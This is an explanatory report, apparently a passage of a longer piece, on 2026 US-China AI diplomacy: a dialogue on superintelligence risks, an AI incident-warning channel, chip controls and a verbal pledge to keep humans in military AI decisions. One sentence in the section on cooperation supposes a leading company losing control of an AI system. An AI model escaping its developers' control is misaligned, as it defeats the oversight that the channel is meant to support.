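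At the White House in September, the two leaders set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, using Trump's preferred term for the technology. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. For example, it is not known whether the United States would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

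In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected a wider programme, in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He said the aim was to reduce shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". None of this requires either country to share models or chips. The administration also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

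The controls and the talks came within days of each other. The State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing the next day. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing had a strong one available, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Yet Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November, and they held their third meeting the next day. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, and that the two sides announced no major breakthrough.

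Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human taking part. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes this. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons but is a much weaker commitment. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and neither government could easily check how the other's commanders use AI.

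### What is operating

The incident channel was not operating by mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That can work when relations are good, as they were in Shenzhen, but a permanent channel is meant to work when they are bad, with named people on each side who know what to report and have practised doing it.

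The events of November show at least that chip controls need not stop rivals from talking about safety. China went ahead with the meeting despite a new restriction three days earlier, and the United States did not make the talks depend on Chinese concessions over chips. Both governments have a reason to keep the two subjects separate, because a warning about a dangerous AI system helps the country that receives it, regardless of which chips that country can buy.

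The evidence does not show actual cooperation, however. The agreements so far have not required either side to give anything up, and neither government has announced that it has sent a warning or handed over a testing method. Cooperating during a real incident would be harder, because the government giving the warning might have to admit that one of its leading companies had lost control of a system, or reveal what that system could do. Rivals have also cut off such channels in anger. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

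The rapport between Trump and Xi makes the talks easier to hold, but the talks have little protection if that rapport fades. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce lapses and China restricts minerals in response to the chip rules, the two governments will have to decide whether to keep building the incident channel during a trade war.
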